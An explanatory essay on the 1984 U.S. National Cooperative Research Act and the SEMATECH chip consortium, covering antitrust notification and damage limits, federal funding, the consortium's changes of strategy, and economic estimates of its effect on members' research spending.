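A research market consists of the organizations that could do comparable research, which may not be the companies that sell the current product. The conference report directed courts to ask which firms have both the ability and the incentive to do the work, judging by their goals, facilities, technologies and other assets. A firm that has never sold a memory chip might count if it has the right laboratory and a reason to enter. Foreign firms count too, so a venture of all the American companies in an industry could have a modest share of the research market if strong laboratories in Japan and Europe were working on the same problem. If foreign firms were far behind, the same venture might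 control nearly all of the market.

Shares of research are hard to measure because research isn't sold in standard units. The Justice Department planned to use research spending, adjusted for each firm's productivity. Congress set no maximum share, but the conference report said, as a rough guide, that a venture is unlikely to be too inclusive if four or five others of equal size could still form. That means a share of 17 to 20 percent, which agrees with Baxter's figure.

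A venture can be larger if the research needs it. The conference committee accepted that some projects might have to include a whole industry, and that leaving a competitor out could then be the bigger problem. In 1985 the Justice Department cleared a $6 million venture that, according to Wright, included all four American manufacturers of centrifugal pumps. Under the companies' precautions, an independent contractor would run the research, the board members could have no responsibility for pricing or marketing at their own companies, and they would keep records of every meeting and telephone call.

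Courts must also look at product markets, because companies whose joint laboratory faces plenty of research competition may be the only sellers of an existing product.

### Notifying the government

Companies that want the limit on damages must disclose their venture. Any member can do this for the group by notifying the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission in writing, at the same time, no later than 90 days after the members sign their agreement. Ventures that already existed had until January 9, 1985, 90 days after the date of the act.

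A notification under the 1984 act need only name the parties and state the nature and objectives of the venture, without describing individual experiments. The conference report gave "research and development to promote the mutual interests of the parties" as an example that would be too vague, but otherwise left the level of detail to the companies. The companies have a reason to be accurate, since a court will later compare what they did with what they disclosed.

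Within 30 days of receiving the notification, one of the two agencies must publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, that names the members and describes the field of research in general terms. The limit on damages takes effect on publication, or after the 30 days if the agency has published nothing. Members see the notice before publication and can withdraw their filing to keep the project private. The rest of their submission stays exempt from freedom of information requests.

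If a company joins or leaves, the venture has another 90 days to report it. If it misses that deadline, all the members lose their protection. When the venture takes up a new line of research, it has to file again to cover it, but the old work stays protected.

The agencies publish the notice but do not approve the venture, and they remain free to investigate or sue. A court can consider the filing only as evidence that the members qualify for the limit on damages, and no one may treat a venture's failure to notify as a sign of guilt. Companies that want to know whether the Justice Department intends to challenge their project have to request a business review letter separately. Wright reports that ventures continued to seek these letters after notifying, so registration evidently had not removed all of their worries.

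### What a plaintiff recovers

Suppose a consortium of large manufacturers develops a process that nobody can compete without, and unreasonably refuses to license it to a smaller rival. The rival loses $40 million in sales and wins its antitrust suit five years later.

If the consortium never notified the government, the rival recovers three times its loss, or $120 million, plus its legal costs. If the consortium did notify, the rival recovers $40 million, its legal costs, and interest from the earliest date it can show it was harmed. The act sets interest at the rate that federal courts apply to unpaid judgments. At 8 percent a year, without compounding, five years of interest comes to $16 million. The table is based on legal costs of $3 million in either case and no court-awarded interest on treble damages.

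| | Venture notified | Venture did not notify |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | $40 million | $120 million |
| Interest | $16 million | none |
| Legal costs | $3 million | $3 million |
| Total | $59 million | $123 million |

Notification reduces what the consortium owes by slightly more than half. Because of interest, the reduction is smaller than the word "detrebling" suggests, and the interest grows the longer the case lasts. After ten years, the interest would be $32 million, and the notified consortium would owe $75 million in total. A judge can refuse some or all of the interest if awarding it would be unjust.

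The lower figure applies only if the notification covers the harmful conduct and the rival sues after the notification takes effect. A consortium that files on its eightieth day can therefore be protected for what it did on its first, provided that nobody has sued yet. But if the members had caused the $40 million loss by dividing up customers, the notification would not protect them, because dividing up customers is not joint research. They would also face treble damages if they violated an earlier court order against the same conduct.

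The act applies the same limit on damages to suits by state governments and to suits under state law. Otherwise a plaintiff could have avoided the federal limit by suing under a state statute that still trebled damages.

A hypothetical case illustrates Metzenbaum's worry about private enforcement. The members gain $40 million from breaking the law and have a one in three chance of being caught. With treble damages, which make up for undiscovered violations, they can expect to pay $40 million on average, leaving legal costs aside, so the violation earns them nothing. With single damages and five years of interest, the average payment falls to about $19 million, and the violation is profitable.

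Registration makes ventures somewhat easier to watch because the public knows they exist, but a small rival won't learn much from a notice that gives only the members' names and a general field of research.

### Who pays for the lawsuit

In an ordinary antitrust case, a defendant that wins still pays its own lawyers. Under the 1984 act, a defendant that substantially prevails in a suit over joint research recovers its costs, including a reasonable attorney's fee, if the plaintiff's claim or conduct of the case was "frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation, or in bad faith".

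The House bill would have made the loser pay the winner's legal fees in every case. The conference committee rejected this because it did not want to deter plaintiffs with honest but uncertain claims, and it borrowed a standard that the Supreme Court had applied to employment discrimination suits. Under that standard, a losing plaintiff may owe the defendants' fees only if the case was baseless. The sum may then be large, since a venture with twenty members may have twenty sets of lawyers. Judges can also reduce an award if the winning side conducted part of the case in bad faith. As with the rule of reason, companies do not have to notify the government of their venture to benefit from this provision.

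This probably gave some protection against suits like the one Alioto had threatened, if those suits were as weak as MCC's members believed. It gives less protection against a rival that has a plausible claim but is really suing to cause delay. Wright gives the example of Chrysler, which sued over a joint car factory planned by General Motors and Toyota, then dropped the suit one day before announcing a similar venture with Mitsubishi. The 1984 act would not have covered the General Motors and Toyota factory, because it was a production venture, but a company suing to delay joint research would not much care whether its damages were trebled.

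### What stayed illegal

Representative Peter Rodino, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, told the House, "We are creating no exemptions for anticompetitive behavior." He was right. Price fixing and market division remained illegal per se and open to criminal prosecution, even among companies in a joint research venture. The government could still sue to break up a registered venture, and private plaintiffs could still seek an injunction against it.

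Joint research could also remain illegal under the rule of reason. Besides the familiar dangers of price collusion, excluded competitors and slower innovation, the conference report warned of ventures with so many members that too few independent research efforts would remain. The committee considered any agreement to slow innovation, or to unreasonably discourage the use of the venture's discoveries, highly anticompetitive. The Justice Department took a similar view of partners who promised to give up all their independent research.

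In a 1985 survey of economists who study industrial organization, 46 percent expected the act to make American firms less competitive by giving them cover for illegal conduct such as price fixing. 85 percent expected more joint research, though most commonly only a trivial amount more. The economists made these predictions before there was any real experience with the act.

By early 1986 there was no reported litigation under the act, according to Wright, so no judge had decided how to define a research market or how closely a venture's conduct had to match its notification. Congress had expected judges to work out such rules as cases arose, but suits over joint research were already rare, and the act made them less profitable for plaintiffs. A company that wanted certainty about a difficult project still had to rely on the statute, the conference report and its lawyers' judgment.

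### The 2004 extension to standards bodies

In 2004 Congress extended the act to organizations that write technical standards, such as the specification that lets one company's plug fit another's socket. Competitors have to cooperate to write a standard, and the standard can ruin a firm whose product does not comply. That firm may then sue both the organization and the competitors who voted against its product.

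The amended text, U.S. Congress' *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1993), protects a standards development organization while it develops, revises, interprets or maintains a voluntary consensus standard. The protection also covers using the standard to check whether products conform, and the organization's intellectual property policies. A court must apply the rule of reason to these activities. If the organization notifies the two agencies within 90 days of starting work, successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual loss, interest and costs from it. The organization must disclose its name, principal place of business, and documents showing the nature and scope of the work.

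To qualify, an organization must have procedures that provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. A few large companies that write a specification in private and then announce it would have trouble meeting those conditions. Congress also excluded exchanges of price and cost information that the standard does not require, and any agreement to divide markets or to set or restrain prices.

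The definition of a standards development organization expressly excludes "the parties participating" in it, which leaves out the companies that take part. Congress added that the limit on damages does not change the liability of anyone who directly participates in an activity that a court finds illegal, is not a full-time employee of the organization, and belongs to a business likely to benefit directly from the standard. The act's rules on legal costs do not apply to these people either.

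Suppose engineers from five manufacturers sit on a standards committee and vote for a safety test that they know a sixth company's product will fail for no good technical reason. The sixth company loses $40 million and wins its suit. If the standards organization had filed a notification, it would owe the $40 million plus interest and costs, but the five manufacturers could still face a claim for three times the loss, or $120 million.

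This line is sensible if the aim is to protect the organizer without protecting competitors who misuse the process. Many standards bodies have little money and no product to sell, whereas the manufacturers stand to gain from excluding a rival. A company also cannot get the limit on its own damages merely by moving its cooperation into a standards committee. It has to join a venture that fits the act's separate definition and notify the government of it.

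## SEMATECH: how it was built and run

SEMATECH, short for semiconductor manufacturing technology, was the best-known consortium to register under the 1984 act. Fourteen American companies formed it in 1987 and 1988 to catch up with Japanese chip makers. Its budget was about $200 million a year. The companies paid half, and the Defense Department paid nearly all of the rest.

### The national security argument

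In December 1985 a senior Pentagon official asked the Defense Science Board, which advises the Defense Department on technology, what the chip industry's decline would mean for weapons. The board's task force compared 25 semiconductor products and processes. It found Japanese companies ahead in 12, American companies ahead in 5 and rough parity in 8, according to GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989). (GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, audits federal programs for Congress.)

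The Defense Science Board (1987) sent the task force's report to the Secretary of Defense that February. American forces relied on superior technology to win, and the task force considered it unacceptable to depend on foreign suppliers for the chips behind that technology. The Defense Department accounted for only a small part of American chip makers' sales, so the task force wanted to strengthen the commercial industry that supplied the military. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the task force asked the Pentagon to give a new manufacturing institute about $200 million a year for five years.

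The chip makers were already planning something similar. Their trade association had set up a task force in September 1986, and Charles Sporck, the president of National Semiconductor, led a committee that proposed a manufacturing consortium. They chose manufacturing because it was American companies' greatest weakness. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, later told a National Academies meeting that Japanese plants produced two to three times as many wafers as American plants with the same equipment. A wafer is a silicon disk on which a factory makes hundreds of chips at once. In 1986, 75 percent of the chips on a Japanese wafer passed their electrical test, compared with 60 percent on an American one.

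The Reagan administration at first opposed a consortium of industry and government, according to *The Tunnel at the End of the Light* in Issues in Science and Technology. Other critics accepted that the industry needed help but did not want it to come from the Pentagon. The Los Angeles Times commentary *Breaking the Grip of High-Tech Imports* warned that Pentagon help would place the military at the center of a commercial industry.

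Congress nevertheless authorized the grants, worth $100 million a year, in the annual defense bill of December 1987. A former Commerce Department official gave GAO two reasons for choosing the Defense Department. He thought only national security could justify federal participation in a private research consortium, and no other agency had enough money, since Congress had not appropriated new funds.

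### Members, dues and votes

SEMATECH's fourteen founding members were Advanced Micro Devices, AT&T, Digital Equipment, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR, Rockwell and Texas Instruments. Together they had about 80 percent of American chip-making capacity, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992). Some, such as Intel, made chips to sell, while others made them mainly for their own products, so the two groups competed less with each other than one might expect of fourteen chip makers.

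SEMATECH admitted only American companies. In 1988 it turned away NEC, a Japanese company with a chip factory in the United States, according to Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited*. The 1984 act did not require the exclusion, but NEC had taken part in Japan's VLSI project, and Congress was paying for SEMATECH so that American companies could overtake such rivals.

The companies that supplied chip makers with machines and materials formed a separate organization, SEMI/SEMATECH, which also admitted only American companies. It had 138 members by 1992 and held one seat on SEMATECH's board.

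SEMATECH based each chip maker's dues on its semiconductor sales in the previous year. A company that mainly built electronic equipment could instead pay according to the value of the chips it bought. Dues generally ranged from $1 million to $15 million a year. The minimum made membership relatively expensive for small companies. A company with $50 million in sales would have paid at least 2 percent of that amount, while one with $2 billion in sales and dues of $15 million would have paid 0.75 percent.

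Each member had one vote on the board regardless of its dues. Members committed to four years of full funding and had to give two years' notice before leaving. A company that joined late also owed dues for every year since the consortium began. SEMATECH introduced this rule to discourage companies from waiting to see whether the consortium succeeded before paying.

Member companies also lent staff to SEMATECH. In 1991, 219 of its 716 staff were on loan, usually for two years, and they made up nearly 60 percent of the technical staff. These loans were SEMATECH's main way of passing on its results, because the staff took what they had learned back to their employers.

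### The federal half

In April 1988 the Secretary of Defense put the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in charge of the grants. DARPA would not sign an agreement until SEMATECH promised to write a more detailed plan and to spend at least 20 percent of its budget on research outside its own laboratories. After that, DARPA attended board meetings but had no vote. SEMATECH's chief administrative officer told GAO that DARPA had not pushed the consortium toward military research, so the fear of Pentagon control seems to have been exaggerated.

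Federal, state and local governments together could pay no more than half of the research costs. The table shows what DARPA and the members paid each year, in millions of dollars. The figures are calculated from running totals in GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992).

| | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member companies | 78.4 | 104.7 | 107.4 | 102.5 | 393.0 |
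| DARPA | 77.0 | 104.7 | 84.0 | 104.6 | 370.3 |

DARPA's payments dipped in 1990 because of timing, as the agency still owed $23.4 million in matching funds at the end of the year. Over the whole period of federal support, the government paid $848 million and the members paid $863 million, according to SEMATECH's (1997) final report to the Defense Department.

Taxpayers also covered a small part of the private half. Five members told GAO that they had included part of their dues or the pay of their loaned staff in the overhead they charged on government contracts. The two largest estimates were $2.4 million and $1.3 million, each spread over several years.

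SEMATECH invited every state to bid for its factory and chose Austin in January 1988. Texas provided land and an office building and paid to convert part of a warehouse into a chip factory.

In the defense bill, Congress created a council of five officials and seven outside members to advise on SEMATECH's goals. Almost two years later the council had never met, because the Secretary of Defense had not sent the President names for the seven outside members. Outside accountants and GAO still checked the spending every year.

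### What the antitrust relief added

SEMATECH notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission on April 22, 1988, and the notice appeared in the Federal Register on May 19 (Department of Justice 2015). By then the members had set up the corporation and chosen Austin, and Congress had appropriated the first $100 million. The members evidently did not need the limit on damages to be in force before they started, but they knew they could register, and the rule of reason already applied to them.

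This protection was more useful to SEMATECH than to most ventures. Congress's rough guide was that a venture was unlikely to be too large if it left room for four or five others like it. SEMATECH had 80 percent of the country's capacity, so no second American consortium could have matched it. Its lawyers would have had to argue that its real research rivals were in Japan. That argument was strong, but a company that could not join SEMATECH might still have sued, and registration limited the damages it could win.

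People have often overstated the antitrust relief SEMATECH received. T.J. Rodgers, who ran the chip maker Cypress Semiconductor and testified against SEMATECH in 1987, writes in *Semiconductor Subsidies?* (2025) that it received exemptions from the antitrust laws, which he calls a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The 1984 act gave no exemption, and executives of SEMATECH's member companies could still have gone to prison for fixing prices. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *SEMATECH semiconductor manufacturing equipment development* credits the act with making the consortium possible. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that chip makers founded the Semiconductor Research Corporation before the act, although the corporation paid universities for research, which carried less legal risk than working on manufacturing together.

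Federal money paid for half of a program that had spent $990 million by the end of 1992, including $177 million on the factory and other buildings. It also gave the government influence over the research plan, which registration did not. DARPA believed the money had been critical in 1987, when many experts thought the companies would be unable to cooperate.

In 1992 GAO asked the twelve remaining members whether they would make up the difference if the government cut its share from $100 million to $80 million, and ten said they would not. But companies that wanted the grant to continue had an incentive to say no, and Flamm and Wang report that members paid more after the subsidy ended than before. Federal money therefore probably mattered most at the beginning, when nobody knew whether the consortium would work. Antitrust relief reduced the members' legal risk but gave them no money to build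 a factory.

### Why SEMATECH stopped developing whole processes

SEMATECH planned to develop complete manufacturing processes in its Austin factory and hand them to its members. The executives who wrote the plan in 1987 intended to spend more than 80 percent of the budget inside the consortium. The factory would first make chips with lines 0.8 microns (millionths of a meter) wide, then 0.5, then 0.35. The members hoped to overtake Japan with the 0.35-micron chips by the end of 1992.

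SEMATECH borrowed its first manufacturing processes so that it could start quickly. AT&T provided one for a static memory chip, along with partly finished wafers and staff who knew how to run the process, and IBM provided one for an advanced DRAM. The Austin factory completed its first chips with AT&T's process in March 1989, three days ahead of schedule.

But AT&T regarded the detailed process as a trade secret, so SEMATECH could use it in Austin but not share the data with the other members. Its engineers could have worked out how to get more good chips from each wafer, but the other thirteen companies would not have benefited. SEMATECH therefore stopped once it had shown that the factory could make the chip. For the next stage it paid Hewlett-Packard to design new test chips, on terms that let every member have the process data.

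Secrecy was only one reason for the change of plan. In early 1989, SEMATECH's managers realized they lacked the resources for everything they had promised, so they cut the work on IBM's chip to the later manufacturing steps. The chief operating officer also thought that making wafers from start to finish duplicated what the members already did in their own factories.

The members' suppliers were in trouble as well. In early 1989 a SEMATECH study found that members expected to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their most advanced factories from American companies and most of the rest from Japan. SEMATECH concluded that American equipment makers would not survive such a loss of sales. The members feared having to depend on Japanese suppliers for their most important machines. The chip makers themselves were in better shape. Several members expanded or resumed memory chip production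 that year, according to the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH's *A Report to Congress*.

SEMATECH reorganized in May 1989 around separate equipment projects. By 1991 it was spending about 48 percent of its budget on outside research, mostly through contracts with suppliers. It was using about 60 percent of its factory's capacity. GAO thought that if SEMATECH had studied the suppliers carefully at the start, it would have directed money to them sooner and might have built a cheaper factory.

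The biggest project was for steppers, the machines that project a circuit's pattern onto a wafer. Japanese companies had more than 80 percent of the world market by 1991. SEMATECH budgeted $145 million through 1992 for advanced lithography, mainly with two American suppliers, GCA and Silicon Valley Group. GCA produced better machines, but too few customers bought them, and its factory closed in 1993.

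Equipment was easier to share than manufacturing processes. Intel and Motorola could both buy a stepper improved through the joint work and still keep their own process recipes secret from each other.

### Common tests and a shared roadmap

SEMATECH also gave chip makers and suppliers a common way to test equipment. Its engineers ran statistically designed experiments to find a machine's best settings, then "marathon" runs to see how reliably it worked over time. A supplier whose machine passed one accepted test did not have to prove it to each customer by a different method.

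The consortium also tested equipment in members' own factories. It bought fourteen GCA steppers and lent them to four companies, which ran them in regular production. The companies had to share data on how the steppers performed, but not the designs of the chips they were making. They could then buy the machines at their depreciated value, and IBM bought its four for $2.3 million.

At least eight members adopted SEMATECH's model for calculating the full cost of a machine, and more than a hundred suppliers asked for the software. The model counts operating costs and ruined wafers as well as the purchase price. Suppose one machine costs $2 million and another $3 million, and each handles 100,000 wafers a year. If the cheaper one ruins an extra 1 percent of wafers worth $500 each, that wastes $500,000 a year, so the more expensive machine makes up the difference in price in two years.

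Common specifications also saved suppliers from having to meet each customer's requests separately. Silicon Valley Group had been trying to develop 28 modifications to one machine at once because chip makers wanted different things. A SEMATECH team ranked the requests, and the top ten became the standard version. This cut development time by nine months.

This work required engineers from competing companies to discuss manufacturing problems with each other. Members told GAO that they had often been guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with similar faults. They called the information they exchanged "precompetitive", meaning it concerned tools and methods they all needed rather than the products they competed to sell.

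Later, SEMATECH and the chip makers' trade association coordinated the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. Industry, government and universities used it to agree on what future chips would require and which research had to come first. A supplier could then start on a machine years before its customers needed it. Competitors also learned a good deal from the roadmap about where the industry was heading, though each company remained responsible for its own research and products.

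### Members who left and companies that never joined

The change of plan did not suit Harris and LSI Logic, which had joined for better manufacturing methods and were less interested in developing new equipment with suppliers. Both told GAO that they had not received the returns they expected, while six other members said they were at least breaking even. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992, and Flamm and Wang count three withdrawals that year.

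Smaller companies objected to the dues. Rodgers says SEMATECH's board set them so high that Cypress could not afford to join. In 1992 GAO interviewed executives of ten chip makers outside the consortium, including Cypress, and most said they had stayed out mainly because they could not pay the $1 million minimum. The ten companies had generally gained little or nothing from SEMATECH's research, although half the executives thought it was helping the industry as a whole at least moderately.

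SEMATECH replied that its dues protected small members. The largest companies could not dominate, it argued, because the dues had a maximum as well as a minimum and every company had one vote and equal access to the technology. These rules address small members' worry about being outvoted, but they do not help a company that cannot afford to join. SEMATECH did agree in principle that after 1992 it would stop charging new members for past years.

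Rodgers's more serious complaint was about equipment. He says his engineers called from a trade show to say they had been unable to see an advanced etching machine, which the supplier was keeping in a private room. By his account, SEMATECH denied having any secret arrangement, but he later obtained a contract, signed by SEMATECH's chief operating officer, that delayed sales to outsiders for a year.

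Rodgers was a committed opponent writing more than three decades later, but GAO confirms his main point. SEMATECH's early contracts with suppliers gave members the exclusive right to buy new or improved equipment for one year. The clause was aimed at Japanese chip makers, but it applied equally to American companies outside the consortium, whose taxes helped pay for the machines. A new generation of chips arrived every few years, so a year's delay could be costly. A lawyer could also have argued that the clause restricted marketing and so fell outside the 1984 act.

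The members' motive for the clause was reasonable, since companies would have little incentive to pay dues if outsiders could buy the same machines on the same day. But an exclusive year hurt the suppliers SEMATECH was trying to save, because it kept them from selling to most of the world. Japan alone bought 42 percent of all chip-making equipment in 1991. That year SEMATECH dropped the exclusive right and kept only a right for members to order and receive new equipment first. Suppliers could then sell to anyone, including Japanese companies, once a product was ready for market.

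SEMATECH claimed in its final report that outsiders could buy the equipment on an equal basis with members. GAO's account of the contracts contradicts this for the years before 1991, and even the later terms gave members priority.

### After the federal money

DARPA had planned since 1992 to end its special funding for SEMATECH and make the consortium compete for grants with companies and universities, but Congress continued the funding for several more years. In July 1994, with American chip makers again leading the world market, SEMATECH's board voted to give up federal funding. The Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) gives fiscal year 1996 as the last year the board would accept federal funds, while a GAO follow-up gives 1997. SEMATECH's own report resolves most of the discrepancy by dating the final appropriation, of $50 million, to late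 in fiscal 1996.

The rule against foreign companies soon ended too. In 1995 SEMATECH decided to work with foreign chip makers on equipment for larger wafers, 300 millimeters across. A larger wafer holds more chips, but every supplier had to redesign its machines to handle it, and foreign partners could share the cost. The separate company for this project became International SEMATECH in 1998, and the original consortium merged its work into that company the following year. When Flamm and Wang wrote, International SEMATECH had eight American and five foreign members.

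This was a different organization from the one Congress had funded to beat Japan, but its members still found antitrust protection useful and continued to report membership changes under the 1984 act.

In 2007 SEMATECH moved its headquarters from Austin to Albany, where New York State was subsidizing chip research. Rodgers says SEMATECH sold its Austin factory for $24 million, paid in services rather than cash. By 2015 Seagate, ON Semiconductor and several other companies had withdrawn, and that year SUNY Polytechnic Institute, a college of New York's state university, absorbed what remained of the consortium.

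## What SEMATECH changed

SEMATECH's members kept paying after federal funding ended, so most of them must have thought it worth the money. Whether the public gained is harder to establish, because companies can profit from sharing research that each would otherwise repeat, but also from agreeing to do less research. Economists have tried to find out which happened at SEMATECH, using a theory of when joint research leads companies to do more research.

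### When cooperation raises research

The standard model comes from *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988). Two firms that make the same product each choose how much research to do, and then how much to produce. Research lowers a firm's cost per unit, and its rival gets part of the benefit for free.

If a firm does x units of research and its rival does y, the firm's unit cost is A − x − βy, where A is the unit cost before any research and β, between 0 and 1, is the share of the rival's cost saving that the firm gets for free. The price is a − bQ, where Q is the two firms' total output. Research costs a firm γx²/2, so each further reduction in unit cost is more expensive than the last.

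If the firms decide everything separately, each does this much research:

(a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

If they choose their research together to maximize their combined profit, but still compete in output, each does this much:

(a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The second amount is larger only if β is more than one half, because a firm's research both helps and hurts its rival. It lowers the rival's costs through the spillover, but it lowers the firm's own costs by more, so the firm can take sales from the rival. In the model, one more unit of research changes the rival's output by (2β − 1)/3b. If b is 1, the rival sells 0.2 units less when β is 0.2 and 0.2 units more when β is 0.8. Firms that decide together consider this effect, so they cut research when it hurts the partner and expand it when it helps.

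The table gives the results for a − A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 2. It includes a third arrangement, in which the firms also collude on output.

| Spillover β | What the firms decide together | Research per firm | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Nothing | 2.63 | 8.77 |
| 0.2 | Research only | 1.59 | 7.94 |
| 0.2 | Research and output | 1.83 | 6.10 |
| 0.8 | Nothing | 1.75 | 8.77 |
| 0.8 | Research only | 3.13 | 10.42 |
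| 0.8 | Research and output | 3.78 | 8.40 |

When the spillover is large, joint research increases both research and output, so buyers pay less. Colluding on output as well increases research further, but buyers end up with less of the product than if the firms had never cooperated. This supports the line Congress drew in 1984 between joint research and agreements on production. When the spillover is small, buyers do best if the firms do not cooperate at all. (The 1988 article ranked research under full collusion too high in this case, and d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected it in an erratum.)

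In this example, joint research raises each firm's profit either way, from 12.3 to 13.2 when β is 0.2 and from 16.2 to 17.4 when it is 0.8. Companies' enthusiasm for a joint project is therefore poor evidence that it will lead to more research.

The spillover also depends on the companies' own arrangements. The erratum suggests that it is larger for general research than for work on a specific product, and larger among partners than between partners and outsiders. In a fully shared laboratory, the spillover β would be 1. The formulas then give 4 units of research per firm if the partners set their contributions together, but only 1.43 if each sets its own, because each would rather use the other's results. Sharing results without a rule on contributions can therefore reduce research.

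SEMATECH fits neither case neatly, because its members paid fixed dues for common projects and went on competing through their own research. Flamm and Wang also point out that the theory excludes government subsidies and generally assumes that every firm in the industry joins.

### The $300 million estimate

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared SEMATECH members' research spending with that of other American companies. They used accounts from 1970 to 1993 for 71 firms listed as semiconductor businesses in a financial database. The sample included only six of SEMATECH's fourteen founders: Advanced Micro Devices, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, National Semiconductor and Texas Instruments. IBM and AT&T, for example, were missing because chips were not their main business.

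Members' average research spending rose from 10.5 percent of sales before 1988 to 11.4 percent afterward, while other companies' spending rose from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. That comparison could mislead, because new companies kept entering the industry and a young company may spend heavily on research before it has much to sell. Irwin and Klenow therefore adjusted for each company's usual level of spending, its spending in the previous year, its age, and industry-wide conditions each year. After these adjustments, they found that membership had reduced research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales.

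Their study estimated that SEMATECH cut research spending by about $300 million in 1991 among the members in the sample, though people often quote the figure as an annual total for the whole consortium. Those members had sales of $20.7 billion that year and spent 10.6 percent of them, or $2.2 billion, on research. If membership lowered that share by 1.4 percentage points, they would have spent 12 percent, or about $2.5 billion, without it.

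Companies counted their SEMATECH dues as research spending, so shifting money from their own laboratories to SEMATECH would not by itself have lowered the total. But their accounts left out the federal half of SEMATECH's budget, about $100 million a year, so some of the drop in their research spending may have come from taxpayers paying for work that the companies would otherwise have funded themselves.

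### Checking the estimate

Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and tried to reproduce the results. They found that Irwin and Klenow's table had swapped the results for research as a share of sales and research as a share of assets. They also found a misplaced decimal point in one version of the estimate, which was published as a fall of 1.04 percentage points but should have been about 0.01.

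The faulty figure came from a calculation that counted every company equally. Flamm and Wang confirmed the fall of 1.53 percentage points found by a second calculation, which gave more weight to companies with more assets. On the same $20.7 billion in sales, the weighted estimate implies a reduction of $317 million, compared with about $2 million for the unweighted one.

Flamm and Wang also questioned the comparison group. Of the 71 firms, 12 did not make or design chips and another 11 made only simple devices such as single transistors, whereas all six members were large manufacturers with broad product ranges. Flamm and Wang tried narrower groups, then added 46 companies and five more years of data. The table gives their estimates of the change in research spending, in percentage points of sales, with standard errors in parentheses. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error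 could easily be due to chance.

| Companies compared | Weighted by assets | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Original sample, corrected | −1.53 (0.52) | −0.01 (0.56) |
| Broad manufacturers only | −1.29 (1.14) | −0.21 (0.90) |
| Broad and specialized manufacturers | −1.52 (0.55) | −0.68 (0.71) |
| The same plus firms that only design chips | −1.21 (0.52) | +0.07 (0.80) |
| Broad manufacturers, extended to 1998 | −2.28 (0.92) | +1.24 (0.74) |
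| All three groups, extended to 1998 | −3.70 (1.37) | −6.53 (8.47) |

The weighted estimates all show a fall, and most are too large to dismiss as chance, but the unweighted estimates show no reliable change. The fall may have been real but concentrated in the largest companies. It may also reflect something other than SEMATECH that happened to a few large companies in those years, although Irwin and Klenow say that leaving out Intel did not change their findings. When Flamm and Wang used a method better suited to data in which each year's spending depends on the previous year's, the standard errors became so large that the results could rule out very little.

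They concluded that the model did not fit the industry well and that SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat. The evidence does not support a much more precise estimate.

Any such comparison has two further limits. Companies chose whether to join, and those that expected to save on research may have been the most eager to do so. Also, if SEMATECH changed research at every chip company, for example by making better equipment available to all, the adjustment for industry-wide conditions would remove that effect from the estimate. Part of its program from 1992 aimed to shorten the time between generations of chip technology, which could have helped non-members as much as members.

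### Less duplication or less effort

Irwin and Klenow give two explanations of SEMATECH's purpose. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, members use the consortium to commit to research that each would rather leave to others, because so much of the benefit goes to rivals. Their total research spending should then rise, by at most the 1 percent of sales they owed in dues. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, the consortium does research once that each member had been doing separately, so total spending should fall.

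Irwin and Klenow concluded that the fall in members' R&D spending supported the view that SEMATECH helped them share research instead of duplicating it. This weakens the case for the subsidy if, as they argued, companies have every private reason to share costs and do not need the government to pay them to do so.

In the simplest version of the sharing hypothesis, a member paid 1 percent of its sales in dues and gained access to research funded by all fourteen members' dues and an equal government contribution. If a member's total research spending, including dues, fell by 1.4 percent of sales, then it cut its own research by 2.4 percent of sales, so each dollar of dues replaced $2.40 of its own work. That is believable for equipment testing, where several companies had been running much the same trials.

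A fall in research spending can mean that companies have stopped duplicating work or that they are making less effort. If fourteen companies each spend $5 million testing the same machine, they spend $70 million in total. Testing it once in Austin gives them all the same knowledge for $5 million, so spending falls by $65 million. If the fourteen companies instead each drop a different $5 million project after learning that no rival plans anything similar, spending falls by $70 million. The companies' accounts would look almost the same as in the first case, but fourteen projects would be lost.

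SEMATECH's rules make the first explanation more likely, because they did not restrict what members spent on their own research. Members also faced strong Japanese rivals outside the consortium. Irwin and Klenow asked all fourteen past and present members how SEMATECH had affected their total research spending. Of the five that answered, three said it had made no difference, and two said they had been able to spend less because their research had become more efficient. These answers are mild support at best, since members were unlikely to admit that they were competing less.

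Productivity and profits would be better evidence, because both should eventually have fallen behind those of other companies if members had simply made less effort. Members' output per worker grew by an average of 13.1 percent a year after 1988, up from 9.6 percent before, while other companies' growth slipped from 9.2 to 8.9 percent. But productivity varied so much from year to year that Irwin and Klenow could not attribute the difference to SEMATECH. They also found no clear effect on investment in plant and equipment.

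They found that members' profits rose by 5 to 7 percent of sales compared with other companies' profits, and regarded this as broadly consistent with savings on research. But savings of 1.4 percent of sales should raise profits by only about 1.4 percent of sales, so most of the increase must have had other causes, such as strong demand for Intel's microprocessors.

Flamm and Wang also objected to the reasoning about subsidies. In the 1988 model, companies that coordinate their research cut it if spillovers are small, so a fall in spending does not prove that they were merely sharing results. Sharing can also raise spending. For example, two companies might each need $30 million of preliminary research before spending $20 million on a product that will earn $45 million. Neither will start alone, because the total cost would be $50 million. If they split the preliminary work, each pays $35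 million in all and both go ahead, so research spending rises from nothing to $70 million.

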